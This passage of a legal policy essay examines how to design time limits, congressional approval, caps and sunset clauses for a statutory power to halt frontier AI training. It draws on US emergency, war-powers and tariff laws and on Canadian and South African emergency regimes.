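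An AI halt might do better than the tariffs did under this reasoning, because a halt is a prohibition and "prohibit" is on the list. The government would still have to connect an American company's training run to foreign property, perhaps by pointing to foreign investors or customers. It would also face the three Justices who applied the major questions doctrine, who pointed out that no President had used the law for tariffs in half a century. No President has used it to stop a domestic industry from developing its main product, either. Calling the halt an emergency measure would probably not persuade these Justices because, according to SCOTUSblog, the Court had already rejected a similar argument in its student-loan case.

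The wait for a ruling is another reason to name the halt power expressly. The worldwide tariffs had been in place for about ten months when the Court struck them down. If the United States had carried out an international halt under the 1977 law, other governments would have spent that time not knowing whether the courts would uphold it. The statute should list training, fine-tuning, deployment and internal use separately, since a court may treat an omission from a detailed list as deliberate. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson would also have consulted the committee reports on the 1977 law, so sponsors should explain the halt power in the new statute's committee reports too.

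A fixed term would help as well, since the appeals court had objected that the tariffs were "unbounded in scope, amount, and duration".

The ruling ended the tariffs but left the emergency in place. On March 24, 2026, Trump renewed the trade-deficit emergency for another year. He could no longer use it to impose tariffs under the 1977 law, but it can still support other measures. A halt statute could avoid this by ending an activation when a final judgment strikes down all the orders made under it. An official who wanted to continue would then have to certify again.

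### Public health emergencies

Shortening the term does not necessarily shorten the emergency. Under section 319 of the Public Health Service Act, the Secretary of Health and Human Services can declare a public health emergency, which lapses after 90 days unless the Secretary renews it. The Secretary can renew it "on the basis of the same or additional facts", and must notify Congress within 48 hours of the declaration but does not need its approval.

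The government declared COVID-19 an emergency under both laws. The national emergency began on March 13, 2020 and lasted 37 months, with three annual renewals. The public health emergency began on January 31, 2020 and lasted more than 39 months, until May 11, 2023, with 13 renewals. The officials who decided every quarter were no quicker to end the emergency than the President, who decided every year. One case does not prove much, since the disease was dangerous throughout and hospitals had come to depend on the relaxed rules that went with the emergency. But nothing in the record suggests that frequent renewal by the same department does much on its own to end an emergency.

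The opioid emergency has lasted even longer. The acting Secretary declared it on October 26, 2017, and his successors under presidents of both parties had renewed it about 30 times by March 2025. The renewals were reasonable in one sense, because many people were still dying of overdoses. But if an emergency lasts more than seven years, the government has had time to pass ordinary legislation about the problem.

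The danger from advanced AI could be similarly chronic. If a Secretary can renew a halt whenever a risk remains, and no known method removes the risk entirely, every renewal will be justified and the halt will never end. The FRONTIER Act improves on section 319 by requiring a new finding on current facts for each 90-day renewal, but it does not require the Secretary to consider whether a halt is still the right response. A halt statute could also require each renewal finding to state what the previous term achieved and why less restrictive rules would not be enough.

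### Requiring Congress to approve

The ARTICLE ONE Act, which Senator Mike Lee of Utah introduced in March 2019, would reverse the default in the National Emergencies Act, so that a declaration would lapse after 30 days unless Congress approved it by joint resolution. An approved emergency could last a year, and continuing it would require another joint resolution. Congress would consider these resolutions under an expedited procedure. If Congress did not approve an emergency, the President could not declare another over the same circumstances for the rest of his term.

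Under this bill, the border emergency would have ended on March 17, 2019, because the House had already voted against it by a margin of 63 votes and was very unlikely to approve it. *Congressional Oversight, the Executive, and the Legacy of INS v. Chadha*, an analysis by the Project On Government Oversight, argues for a similar requirement in the National Security Powers Act, a separate Senate bill. The President could still act immediately in a real crisis, but Congress would decide whether the emergency continued.

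One objection is that Congress may be unable to act in time, particularly in a disaster that keeps members away from Washington. The pandemic offers some reassurance, since Congress passed a relief law worth about $2 trillion within two weeks of the national emergency declaration. But nearly everyone wanted that bill, whereas the leaders of either house could use a vote to renew a halt to bargain for something else.

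Another objection is workload. If Congress had to approve all 47 current emergencies every year, it would vote on almost one a week, and members would probably stop paying attention. The ARTICLE ONE Act avoids this by exempting emergencies that rely only on the 1977 law. But that exemption covers most emergencies. The Brennan Center marks only seven of the 91 declarations as not involving the 1977 law, and the 2025 tariff emergencies relied on it too, so the bill could have exempted them. Workload is a much weaker objection to a halt statute, because activations would be rare.

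The ban on repeated declarations is meant to stop a President from replacing each lapsed emergency with an identical one, but it would be risky in a halt statute. If a halt lapsed because the Senate ran out of time, the government might be unable to restart it for years, even if the danger was obvious. A better rule would bar a new certification on the same facts only if either house had voted against renewal.

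Thirty days is also too short for the first term of an AI halt. Under the FRONTIER Act's timetable, the Secretary might not rule on a company's challenge until day 40, so Congress would have to vote before anyone had tested the evidence at a hearing. With a 90-day first term and a vote by day 75, members would have the ruling and about five weeks to study it.

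## Fixed time limits and laws that expire

A 90-day limit on a halt is useful only if the halt ends on day 90. Two federal laws end executive action after a fixed number of days unless Congress extends it, and both deadlines arrived in 2026. On the last day of the War Powers Resolution's 60-day count for the Iran war, President Trump told Congress that he needed no authorization because hostilities were over, but he kept a naval blockade in place. A worldwide tariff under section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974 ended on day 150, but new tariffs replaced it the same day.

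### The War Powers Resolution

Congress passed the War Powers Resolution over President Nixon's veto in 1973. It requires the President to report to Congress within 48 hours of sending American forces into hostilities. A 60-day limit starts when the President submits that report or when it was due, whichever comes first, so failing to report does not delay the deadline. When the 60 days end, the President must stop using the forces unless Congress has declared war, authorized the operation or extended the period.

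The president can take up to 30 more days if troops need the time to withdraw safely. CBS News' *As Iran war nears key 60-day deadline, Congress and Trump face choices* quotes David Janovsky of the Project On Government Oversight, who says the extension is not "a 30-day blank check" for more fighting. Although the count depends on the word "hostilities", the War Powers Resolution never defines it.

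NATO's air campaign over Kosovo in 1999 lasted 78 days. The House split 213 to 213 on a resolution supporting it, but Congress funded it in May. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, later concluded that this funding counted as authorization. Under the War Powers Resolution, a spending law counts only if it specifically authorizes the use of force and refers to that Resolution, but the office reasoned that an earlier Congress could not control how a later one gave its approval.

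President Obama relied instead on the definition of "hostilities". American forces began striking Libya on March 19, 2011, and the 60 days ended on May 20. In June, the administration argued that the operation no longer counted as hostilities because there were no American troops on the ground, no American casualties and no sustained exchange of fire. The NATO operation continued until October 31. This reading gives the President more freedom to bomb countries that are less able to shoot back, which Congress is unlikely to have intended.

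Members of Congress sued over both operations, but federal judges dismissed the cases because the members lacked standing, meaning a concrete injury of their own that a court could remedy. That left nobody both willing and able to enforce the deadline.

### The Iran war at day 60

American and Israeli forces attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. Trump notified Congress on March 2, so the deadline was May 1. A ceasefire took hold in early April. The day before the deadline, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told a Senate committee that a ceasefire "pauses or stops" the count. Senator Tim Kaine, a Virginia Democrat, replied that he did not believe the statute supported this.

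Trump wrote in a letter on May 1 that there had been no exchange of fire since April 7 and that the hostilities had therefore "terminated", according to CBS News' *Trump tells Congress "hostilities" with Iran have "terminated"* (2026). More than 50,000 American service members were still in the region.

By April 7, 36 of the 60 days had passed. If the ceasefire only paused the count, the President would have 24 days left when fighting resumed, but if it ended the hostilities, he would have a new 60. Everett (2026), in *Trump seeks to deflate Iran authorization push*, reported that the administration planned to reset the count if the conflict resumed. On that theory, a President could fight for 59 days, stop for a few weeks and start again, as often as he liked.

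Congress objected too late and in the wrong form. A Senate attempt to end the military action failed on April 30 with only two Republican votes. The House voted on June 3 to halt it, according to Scripps News' *House approves war powers resolution, seeking end of US hostilities against Iran* (2026). Later that month, the Senate voted 50 to 48, with four Republicans in favor, for a concurrent resolution directing the President to withdraw. The War Powers Resolution still contains its original clause letting Congress order a withdrawal by concurrent resolution, but The Week's *Trump vs Congress* (2026) notes that such a resolution lacks the force of law. A joint resolution with the same 50 votes would have been 17 short of overriding a veto.

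### Section 122 and the 150-day tariff

Section 122, enacted in January 1975, was dormant for 51 years. In August 1971, President Nixon had put a 10 percent surcharge on imports to protect the dollar. He lifted it after 127 days, and importers challenged it in court. Congress responded with a narrower power in Section 122. The U.S. Code's *Balance-of-payments authority* (2023) provides for a surcharge of up to 15 percent to deal with, among other things, "large and serious United States balance-of-payments deficits". The surcharge can last no more than 150 days "unless such period is extended by Act of Congress".

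No President used section 122 until February 20, 2026. That day, the Supreme Court struck down the emergency tariffs in *Learning Resources*, and Trump announced a 10 percent surcharge under section 122, citing the trade deficit among other reasons. The surcharge took effect on February 24.

#### What counts as a deficit

The trigger had become outdated. A country's balance of payments records all its transactions with the rest of the world. In 1975, officials used "balance-of-payments deficit" to mean a shortfall in certain groups of transactions that put pressure on the gold reserves. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974* (2026) explains that floating exchange rates removed that pressure, and that the Commerce Department stopped publishing the three official measures of the deficit in 1976, less than two years after Congress enacted the trigger.

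In modern accounts, the whole balance of payments always adds up to zero. If *b*<sub>1</sub>, *b*<sub>2</sub>, …, *b*<sub>*n*</sub> are the balances of the separate accounts, then

*b*<sub>1</sub> + *b*<sub>2</sub> + … + *b*<sub>*n*</sub> = 0,

and unless every account balances exactly, at least one must be negative. A President who can choose which account to look at will therefore always find a deficit. The Court of International Trade made this point when it ruled against the surcharge by two votes to one on May 7. The majority held that "balance-of-payments deficits" meant what Congress had meant by it in 1974, and that the President's proclamation identified no such deficit. It also warned, in a passage quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *US Court of International Trade Rules Against Trump's Section 122 Tariffs* (2026), that the government's flexible reading "proves too much".

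The government had earlier argued the opposite. While defending the emergency tariffs in 2025, its lawyers told the appeals court that section 122 had no "obvious application", because trade deficits are "conceptually distinct from balance-of-payments deficits". The challengers had also changed their position. According to Reason's *In New Tariff Cases, Trump Asserts 'Unreviewable' Power* (2026), the government pointed out that opponents of the emergency tariffs had repeatedly called section 122 the proper law for such tariffs. When a trigger is ambiguous enough to support either position, lawyers will argue for the one that helps their client at the time.

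A tighter definition would not have solved the problem. One draft of the 1970s bill defined a serious deficit as a substantial deficit in either of two official statistics for four quarters in a row. If Congress had enacted that version, the trigger might have become unusable once the department stopped publishing the figures. A halt statute tied to a particular test of AI capabilities could fail the same way if developers abandon the test or every model passes it. As with the computing threshold, the remedy is to state the purpose in the statute and require an official to update the measure.

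#### What happened on day 150

The trade court held the tariff unlawful on day 72, but its order protected only two importers and the State of Washington, according to Mondaq's *Court Of International Trade Holds Section 122 Tariffs Unlawful* (2026). On day 107, the Federal Circuit suspended that order during the government's appeal, finding the government "likely to succeed on the merits", according to AP (2026). Luxton (2026), in *U.S. Global Tariffs*, had predicted in March that the courts were very unlikely to finish within 150 days. Two businesses were still asking the Federal Circuit to preserve the ruling when Law360 published *Temporary Tariffs Exceeded Trump's Power, Fed. Circ. Told*.

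Congress did not extend the surcharge, which ended at 12:01 a.m. on July 24. Section 122 has no expedited procedure for an extension, and Wiseman thought lawmakers were unlikely to vote for one shortly before midterm elections in which the cost of living was a major issue (*Trump administration races the clock to rebuild US tariff wall*, 2026).

Section 122 does not expressly forbid a second proclamation to restart the 150-day count. Ilya Somin, a law professor who filed a brief against the tariffs, warned in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Federal Circuit Stays Enforcement of Ruling Against Trump's Section 122 Tariffs* (2026) that the time limit could "easily be circumvented" if a payments deficit exists at virtually all times. Trump had a better option and did not issue a second proclamation, so no court has had to decide whether a President can restart the count.

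That option was section 301 of the same 1974 Act, which allows tariffs on countries with unfair trade practices and has no 150-day limit. The administration had planned from the start to use the 150 days to prepare tariffs under other laws. As soon as the surcharge ended, the administration imposed new tariffs on 60 economies for failing to ban goods made with forced labor. Those economies supply more than 99 percent of American imports. Mondaq's *New Section 301 Tariffs Demonstrate Rededication To U.S. Trade Policy* (2026) gives the rates as 10 to 12.5 percent, so many importers paid at least as much as before.

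The deadline still had some effect, because section 301, unlike section 122, requires an investigation and a finding about each country's conduct. But when officials reach nearly the same finding about 60 economies within five months, and the resulting tariffs start the moment the old tariff ends, it is hard to believe that the findings determined the outcome.

### Closing the three escapes

Presidents have avoided fixed time limits by redefining the trigger, restarting the count and switching to another statute. A halt statute can make each of these tactics harder.

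| Escape | Example | Clause that would make it harder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Redefining the trigger | "Hostilities" in Libya; "balance-of-payments deficits" in 2026 | Start the count on a published date and let nothing pause it |
| Restarting the count | The planned reset in the Iran war | Cap the total days of halt on the same facts |
| Moving to another statute | Section 301 tariffs in July 2026 | Count days under any other federal law toward the cap |

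The count under section 122 ran from a published proclamation, which helps explain why nobody disputed when day 150 was. The War Powers count can depend on whether hostilities exist, so a President can dispute it every day. A halt's term should run in calendar days from the publication of the certification, even if the danger eases or the government pauses enforcement. This protects only the end date, and an official could still interpret the trigger too broadly. If the first term is 90 days, a court as quick as the trade court would rule with 18 days left.

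A halt is also more like a tariff than a war once the deadline passes. In the war case, the President had to withdraw forces, but no one could make him. When a halt lapses, a company can restart training, and the government would have to persuade a court to stop it. If officials threaten to prosecute the company anyway, it has standing to sue. The company may still hesitate if it needs the government's goodwill, so the statute should say that nobody can be punished for training done after the halt ends.

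Preventing an official from restarting an expired halt is harder. The FRONTIER Act's bar on repeated provisional orders is too strict when a halt has lapsed by accident. The alternative suggested for the ARTICLE ONE Act, a bar that applies only after either house has voted against renewal, is too lenient. Congress never voted on extending the section 122 surcharge, so that rule would have let Trump proclaim it again. Under that rule, congressional leaders who supported a halt but did not want to vote on it could let the official restart it indefinitely.

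A cap on the total would cover both cases. Suppose the statute allows 90-day terms but limits a halt on substantially the same facts to 180 days in total unless Congress passes a joint resolution. If Congress runs out of time to vote on renewal, the official can certify again and give it another 90 days. After day 180, only Congress can continue the halt. The official might claim that the facts have changed, but a court can compare two written findings more easily than it can decide what counts as hostilities.

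The same cap can apply when an official switches from one statute to another. If an official stopped a model for 18 days under an export-control letter and then certified a halt on the same facts, the halt could last 162 days without a vote. Unlike the FRONTIER Act's exclusivity clause, the cap applies even when the official gives a different legal reason, as long as the effect on the company is the same.

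### When the enabling law expires

The limits so far apply to one use of a power. A sunset removes the power itself, and Congress can trigger one by accident.

The federal program to protect chemical plants from terrorists expired even though hardly anyone in Congress had voted to end it. Under the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, the Department of Homeland Security could inspect high-risk sites and require them to have security plans. Congress created the program in 2006 with an expiration date and repeatedly extended it. In July 2023, the House voted 409 to 1 for another extension. Senate leaders then tried to pass it by unanimous consent, which any senator can block, and Rand Paul of Kentucky objected. The authority expired on July 28, and the department could no longer make companies admit inspectors or follow their security plans. Two years later, Congress had still not restored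 the authority.

A sunset clause can also end a law at a bad time. The Defense Production Act expired on October 20, 1990, while American troops were gathering in the Persian Gulf for war with Iraq. President Bush used other laws to give military orders priority. Congress restored the Act in August 1991, almost six months after the fighting had stopped. It has extended the Act many times since, and in 2018 it set September 30, 2025 as the expiry date for most of the Act.

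Presidents can sometimes make a sunset almost irrelevant. The main export-control law expired in August 2001, and for the next 17 years Presidents kept its regulations in force by declaring an emergency under the 1977 law and renewing that emergency each year. Congress replaced the expired law in 2018 with the Export Control Reform Act, one of the laws Secretary Lutnick used against Fable 5. Here too, the executive relied on another statute, but most of Congress wanted the controls to continue and had not agreed on a new law. If the 1977 law does not cover domestic training, Presidents could not use it in the same way to extend a halt on that training.

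### Savings clauses

A savings clause keeps some effects of a law in force after the law expires. Federal law has a general one for penalties, so the government can still prosecute a company after the sunset for breaking a temporary statute while it was in force, unless the statute provides otherwise. The general clause does not keep a halt order binding after the sunset, so a halted company could restart the next day unless the halt statute had its own savings clause.

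Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act shows how a clause that preserves existing authorizations can keep a program running after its law expires. Section 702 lets the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies without an individual warrant for each target. The Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence certify the program for up to a year at a time, and a special court reviews their certifications. Section 702 expired on June 12, 2026, but the law preserves existing certifications until their own end dates, so the surveillance was expected to continue until March 2027. That would give Congress about nine more months to act before the surveillance stopped.

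A savings clause can also defeat a sunset. When three other surveillance powers expired in March 2020, such a clause let the government keep using them in investigations that had already begun. Some intelligence investigations last for many years, so those powers could remain in use long after they expired.

The safest sunset clause for a halt would let each existing order finish its current term but forbid renewals after the sunset. With 90-day terms, an activation that began the day before the sunset could run for 89 more days, giving Congress time to pass a new law if it wanted one. An official might rush to certify or renew just before the sunset to gain those days, but that risk seems tolerable because the official would still need to make the ordinary findings and could do this only once.

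### Whether sunsets produce real review

In *Temporary Legislation* (2007), the law professor Jacob Gersen argued that legislatures should generally prefer temporary laws when they respond to newly recognized risks. Advanced AI fits that description. A legislature knows little about a new risk at first, he argued, and a temporary law lets it act, learn from the results and decide again. Expiry also gives Congress more influence over the executive, which has to come back for a new law.

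Rebecca Kysar, also a law professor, disputed much of this in *Lasting Legislation* (2011). Many of her examples are tax cuts, which lawmakers set to expire so that the cuts look cheaper under the budget rules, although everyone expects an extension. The deadline also gives interest groups a reason to keep lobbying and donating. A dormant halt statute would lack the organized beneficiaries that tax breaks have, but the companies it might stop would have a reason to lobby against renewing it.

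Experience with surveillance laws offers some support both for and against expiry dates. The Patriot Act of 2001 put an expiry date on 16 surveillance provisions, and in 2006 Congress made 14 of them permanent. Renewals of the others were mostly routine until 2015, when Congress ended the government's bulk collection of telephone records, two years after Edward Snowden revealed its scale. The 2015 deadline probably forced a vote that congressional leaders would otherwise have put off, but earlier deadlines had done little while members and the public did not know how officials were using the power.

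Colorado passed a sunset law in 1976 that put expiry dates on regulatory agencies, and about three dozen states had similar laws by the early 1980s. Several later dropped or suspended them because reviews took a lot of work and closed few agencies. Texas kept its system and has abolished dozens of agencies. Its permanent commission has its own staff, who study each agency well before the deadline and recommend changes. The staff seem to matter at least as much as the expiry date.

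### A sunset on a law meant to wait

Gersen's argument depends on Congress learning something between a law's enactment and its expiry. If nobody uses a halt statute for ten years, Congress learns little about whether the statute's hearings are fair, its deadlines workable or its evidence standard too strict. Congress will learn a great deal about AI in that time and may find the computing threshold out of date, but it can change the threshold without letting the whole power expire.

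An unused law is also easy to lose. Section 702 has intelligence agencies that can describe what they would miss without it, and the chemical security program had inspectors and thousands of regulated sites, yet both expired. A dormant halt statute would have no daily users to defend it. If it must be renewed every five years and each renewal has an 80 percent chance of success, the chance that it survives the three renewals needed to be in force in year 18 is

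0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51 percent.

The 80 percent figure is only an illustration, but even at 90 percent the result is 73 percent. Foreign governments deciding whether to rely on an American promise to halt could do the same calculation. A developer could also plan its largest training run for the months after the law expires.

Section 122 is the best argument for a sunset. Congress wrote it for a monetary system that was already disappearing and left it in place for half a century, and a President then used it for something else. A ten-year sunset would have ended it in 1985 or forced Congress to explain why it was still needed. A permanent halt power could likewise sit unused until an official found a purpose for it that nobody had considered.

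A halt should probably end unless Congress renews it, because it imposes large costs every day. The dormant statute costs companies little before it is triggered, and losing it by accident could be serious, so it should probably stay in force unless Congress repeals it. To keep it from becoming outdated, the statute could create a small review staff, independent of the certifying official, and require it to report every two years on whether the trigger and the threshold still make sense. Congress could use these reports as evidence for an amendment, and a court could use them as a recent record of what the trigger was supposed to mean.

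If sponsors need a sunset to get the votes, ten or fifteen years would be better than two or three. The review staff should report at least a year before expiry. Each house should have an expedited vote on extension, so that one senator's objection could not end the law. The sunset should also fall well away from the end of a Congress, when unfinished bills die.

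## Canada and South Africa: emergencies the legislature must confirm

Canada's Emergencies Act has no expiry date and had been law for 33 years when a government first used it in February 2022. Cabinet can declare an emergency and use the Act's powers the same day, but it must then ask both houses of Parliament to confirm the declaration, and either house can end it. South Africa's constitution requires a simple majority of the legislature to extend an emergency the first time and 60 percent after that. Bruce Ackerman, a law professor at Yale, proposed that the required majority keep rising with each extension. Congress could copy only some of these arrangements.

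### The Canadian Act

Canada's Parliament passed the Emergencies Act in 1988 to replace the War Measures Act. The old Act treated a government proclamation as "conclusive evidence" that a war or insurrection existed, so courts had nothing to review. The first version of the new bill would have let cabinet declare an emergency if it was "of the opinion" that one existed. Parliament changed this to require a belief "on reasonable grounds". Perrin Beatty, the minister responsible, said the change would let people take the government to court over a frivolous declaration.

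Under the Government of Canada's *Emergencies Act* (1988), a declaration lasts up to 90 days for a natural disaster or epidemic and up to 30 days for a "public order emergency", the kind cabinet declared in 2022. For a public order emergency, cabinet needs reasonable grounds to believe that:

- there is a threat to the security of Canada, as defined in the law governing the Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS), the domestic intelligence agency;
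- the situation is urgent, critical and temporary, and seriously endangers people's lives, health or safety;
- it exceeds the capacity or authority of a province;
- no other federal law can deal with it effectively.

A serious threat to Canada's sovereignty or territory can replace both the danger to people and the provincial test, but the government did not rely on such a threat in 2022.

Part VI of the *Emergencies Act* gives a minister seven sitting days to lay a motion for confirmation before each house, along with the reasons for the declaration and a report on consultations with the provinces. Each house must begin debating the motion on its next sitting day. If either house rejects the motion, the emergency ends that day.

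A declaration can continue until day 30 without confirmation, because the Act does not end an emergency when a house fails to vote. The Act also sets no time limit on the debate, and it measures the deadline for starting debate in sitting days rather than calendar days. If cabinet declared an emergency on a Monday and the Senate sat only from Tuesday to Thursday, the Senate might not start debating until day 16.

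Twenty members of the House of Commons or ten senators can force a quicker decision by filing a motion to revoke the declaration. Their house must take up the motion within three sitting days and vote after at most ten hours of debate. A majority in that house alone can end the emergency.

Cabinet can renew a public order emergency any number of times, for up to 30 days each time. For each renewal, it must again believe on reasonable grounds that the emergency will continue, and both houses must be asked to confirm the renewal. Cabinet must also review every order made under the declaration and list the ones it still needs. Either house can strike an order from that list. Between renewals, only both houses together can cancel a single order, although either house can end the whole emergency. A house that objects to only one measure might therefore have to choose between accepting it and ending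 the emergency.

After the emergency, the government must set up an inquiry within 60 days and put its report before Parliament within 360.

### Nine days in February

In late January 2022, truckers and other protesters against COVID-19 rules drove to Ottawa and blocked the streets around Parliament. Others blocked border crossings, including the Ambassador Bridge between Windsor and Detroit, the busiest in Canada. By the time cabinet acted, ordinary policing had cleared several of the blockades. The account in the Federal Court of Appeal's *Attorney General of Canada v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association* (2026) gives these dates:

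| Date in 2022 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| February 13 | Police clear the Ambassador Bridge |
| February 14 | Cabinet declares a public order emergency; police in Coutts, Alberta, arrest 11 people and seize 14 guns |
| February 15 | Cabinet bans certain gatherings and orders banks to freeze participants' accounts |
| February 16 | Ministers put the declaration and their reasons before Parliament |
| February 17–21 | Police arrest 196 people in Ottawa and remove 115 vehicles |
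| February 21 | The House of Commons confirms the declaration |
| February 22 | The motion reaches the Senate |
| February 23 | Cabinet revokes the declaration |

The Commons voted 185 to 151 to confirm the emergency. The governing Liberals did not have a majority and needed the New Democrats' votes. Prime Minister Justin Trudeau had hinted that he would treat a defeat as a loss of confidence in his government, so members had to weigh a possible election as well as whether the emergency was justified. A vote in Congress on a halt would not carry that risk, because a President who loses such a vote stays in office.

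The House of Commons voted on the last day of the police operation in Ottawa, after banks had frozen most of the roughly 257 accounts affected. The Senate never voted, because cabinet revoked the declaration first. In a nine-day emergency, Parliament could do little more than approve what the government had already done. A halt on AI training would last longer, so a vote in the second week would still matter.

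### Three reviews of one decision

#### The Rouleau Commission

Justice Paul Rouleau led the compulsory inquiry, which reported on February 17, 2023, one day before the 360-day limit. He had to examine the circumstances that led to the declaration and how the government used its powers. After hearing from Trudeau, eight other ministers and many more witnesses, he concluded that cabinet had met the legal threshold. He did not find the factual basis overwhelming, and he accepted that reasonable people could disagree with him.

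#### The Federal Court

In January 2024, in *Canadian Frontline Nurses v. Attorney General of Canada*, Justice Richard Mosley of the Federal Court reached the opposite conclusion on whether cabinet's belief was reasonable under the Act. By then the emergency had been over for almost two years, and the government argued that the case was moot, meaning that a ruling would have no practical effect. Mosley heard it anyway, because a later government might use the same powers without guidance from the courts.

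Mosley found that the protests had exceeded a province's capacity only in Ottawa, and that police elsewhere were coping under ordinary law. He also found no adequate evidence of a threat of "serious violence", which the CSIS definition required. The border blockades had done real economic damage, but he did not consider that violence. If the Act had left "threats to the security of Canada" undefined, he would have accepted that cabinet had met the security test. The declaration would still have failed, because he found no national emergency.

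The government appealed, and the Attorney General of Canada's *AGs Factum* (2024) accused Mosley of using hindsight and substituting his own findings for cabinet's. Mosley's judgment gave the government some help, because he wrote that he might have supported the declaration had he been at the cabinet table.

#### The Federal Court of Appeal

On January 16, 2026, three appeal judges unanimously upheld his ruling. They agreed with the government that cabinet has wide discretion over whether to declare an emergency, but held that it has this discretion only once the Act's conditions are met. They treated whether cabinet had reasonable grounds to believe in a threat of serious violence as a legal question with an objective answer. The government wanted "serious violence" to mean anything worse than minor violence, such as throwing tomatoes at politicians. The judges held that a threat to people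 must involve at least bodily harm, and that purely economic losses do not count as violence against property.

They then examined the evidence before cabinet on February 14. The director of CSIS had told the inquiry that his agency never considered the protests a threat to the security of Canada. An official had asked for a second assessment that day, but nobody completed one before the declaration. The final memorandum to Trudeau said a detailed threat assessment would follow "under separate cover", but none was ever written. The memorandum also warned that its conclusion on the security threat "may be vulnerable to challenge".

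The government also failed to show that other laws were inadequate. Its lawyers argued in court that soldiers lacked the training and equipment to move the trucks, but its published reasons did not mention this. It had also blacked out parts of the minutes that might have mentioned it. The judges would not let the lawyers add reasons afterward.

#### Why they disagreed

Rouleau and the judges agreed on most of the events. They reached different conclusions partly because of the wording of the security test, which Rouleau read as leaving more room for cabinet's judgment. He also recommended that Parliament remove the CSIS definition from the Act. That definition was written to limit when an intelligence agency may investigate people. Mosley could see why someone might think it a poor test for an emergency, but he had to apply it. An AI halt statute that borrowed its definition of danger from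 another law could have the same problem, so it would be safer to write a definition for the purpose.

An inquiry can also ask ministers a year later what worried them and give weight to their answers, whereas a court reviewing a decision holds the government to the reasons it gave at the time. An official who certifies a halt should therefore include the threat assessment and the alternatives considered in the certification, even if the statute does not require it.

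The charge of hindsight is weaker against the appeal court than against Mosley. Its judges relied on testimony given months after the emergency, but they used it to establish what information cabinet had on the day, not to show that the feared violence never happened. By requiring an inquiry, Parliament had also helped the people who sued, because some of the most damaging evidence came from it.

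National Magazine's *Federal Court of Appeal says use of Emergencies Act was overreach* includes a better criticism. Van Niejenhuis, a commentator on the ruling, suggests that the court may have underestimated how hard it is to predict the future. Prediction would be harder for AI, because an official might have to certify a danger that no system has yet caused. But the judges required credible evidence that violence was threatened, not that it had broken out. A government that acts before its own threat assessment is finished will struggle to supply that evidence.

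Lawfare presents Canada as an exception to a trend of governments using emergency powers to avoid their legislatures. The ruling is stricter than most, but it came almost four years after the nine-day emergency and is not final. The Supreme Court of Canada agreed on October 22, 2026 to hear the government's appeal, according to the docket for *Attorney General of Canada, et al. v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association* (2026). Written arguments are due as late as May 2027, more than five years after the declaration. Review this slow can influence how a later government uses the power, but it could not have helped anyone whose account was frozen in 2022.

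### Section 37 of South Africa's constitution

The apartheid government imposed states of emergency on parts of South Africa in 1985 and on the whole country from 1986, renewing them each year and detaining thousands of people without trial. The 1996 constitution was written to make that impossible. Section 37 allows a state of emergency only when war, disorder, natural disaster or another public emergency threatens "the life of the nation" and the declaration is necessary to restore peace and order.

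In South Africa, an emergency lapses after 21 days unless the National Assembly, the lower house of Parliament, extends it. Each extension can last up to three months and must follow a public debate. A majority of all members can grant the first extension, but every later one needs at least 60 percent. Courts can rule on the declaration, any extension and anything the government does under them. This check is stronger than Canada's because the emergency ends if the Assembly does nothing.

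#### COVID-19 under another law

The government responded to COVID-19 under the Disaster Management Act of 2002 rather than section 37. A minister declared a national state of disaster on March 15, 2020. A state of disaster lasts three months, and the minister can then extend it by one month at a time without a vote in Parliament. Under the Act, the government confined most people to their homes, closed businesses, and banned the sale of alcohol and tobacco. The state of disaster lasted 750 days, until midnight on April 4, 2022.

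The government would have needed eight extensions to keep a state of emergency in force for that long under section 37, and each one after the first would have required the votes of 60 percent of the Assembly. The African National Congress, then the governing party, held 230 of the 400 seats, enough to pass the first extension alone but ten short of the number needed for each of the others.

Avoiding those votes may not have been the only reason ministers chose the disaster law. Section 37 exists partly to let a government suspend certain constitutional rights, which a state of disaster does not do, and a power to "restore peace and order" is an awkward fit for a pandemic. The rights that stayed in force contributed to a High Court ruling in December 2020 that the ban on tobacco sales had been invalid, though the government had already lifted the ban in August.

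Still, the strict time limits did not constrain the government during the most restrictive two years in the country's democratic history, because it could use a more convenient law. The same could happen to an AI halt statute if officials can stop training for months under an export-control law. The cap suggested earlier would cover this case because it counts days under any federal law toward the same limit.

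### Ackerman's rising majorities

Ackerman took the South African idea further in *The Emergency Constitution* (Yale Law Journal, 2004), which dealt with terrorism after the attacks of September 11, 2001. He accepted that a government may briefly need extraordinary powers to prevent a second attack and reassure the public, but thought each attack would permanently add a little more repression. He did not expect judges to resist during a panic, so he wanted the emergency to become harder to continue over time.

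Under his plan, the executive could act alone for about a week while the legislature met. A simple majority could then continue the emergency for two or three months. The next two months would need 60 percent, the two after that 70 percent, and every further extension 80 percent. In a legislature of 400, with the shares taken from the full membership, an extension that needs *v* votes fails if 401 − *v* members vote no or stay away.

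| Extension | Ackerman: votes needed | Ackerman: members who can block | South Africa: votes needed | South Africa: members who can block |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 201 | 200 | 201 | 200 |
| Second | 240 | 161 | 240 | 161 |
| Third | 280 | 121 | 240 | 161 |
| Fourth and later | 320 | 81 | 240 | 161 |

If 290 of the 400 members always supported an emergency, they could extend it indefinitely in South Africa. Under Ackerman's plan, they would win the first three votes and lose the fourth, so the emergency would end after a little more than six months, or seven if the first extension lasted three months. With 230 supporters, it would end after two or three months under his plan and after almost four in South Africa.

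Ackerman expected the rule to affect the executive long before the last vote, because a president who knows he will need the opposition's support in two months has a reason to use his powers carefully and share information. Ackerman also wanted the opposition to hold a majority of seats on the committees overseeing the emergency, so that members would not have to rely on the government's account when they voted.

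#### Objections

David Cole, a law professor at Georgetown, replied in *The Priority of Morality* (2004) that Ackerman trusted legislatures too much and courts too little. The people who suffer most in an emergency are often foreigners or members of unpopular minorities, so even a large majority may be willing to keep sacrificing them. This objection has little bearing on an AI halt, which would mainly target rich companies with many allies in Congress.

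In *The Anti-Emergency Constitution* (2004), Laurence Tribe and Patrick Gudridge objected to any separate set of rules for emergencies and doubted that a country could keep them apart from its ordinary constitutional law. That worry is serious when the government wants to detain people without evidence, but it matters less for a halt on training, which resembles ordinary business regulation with a time limit.

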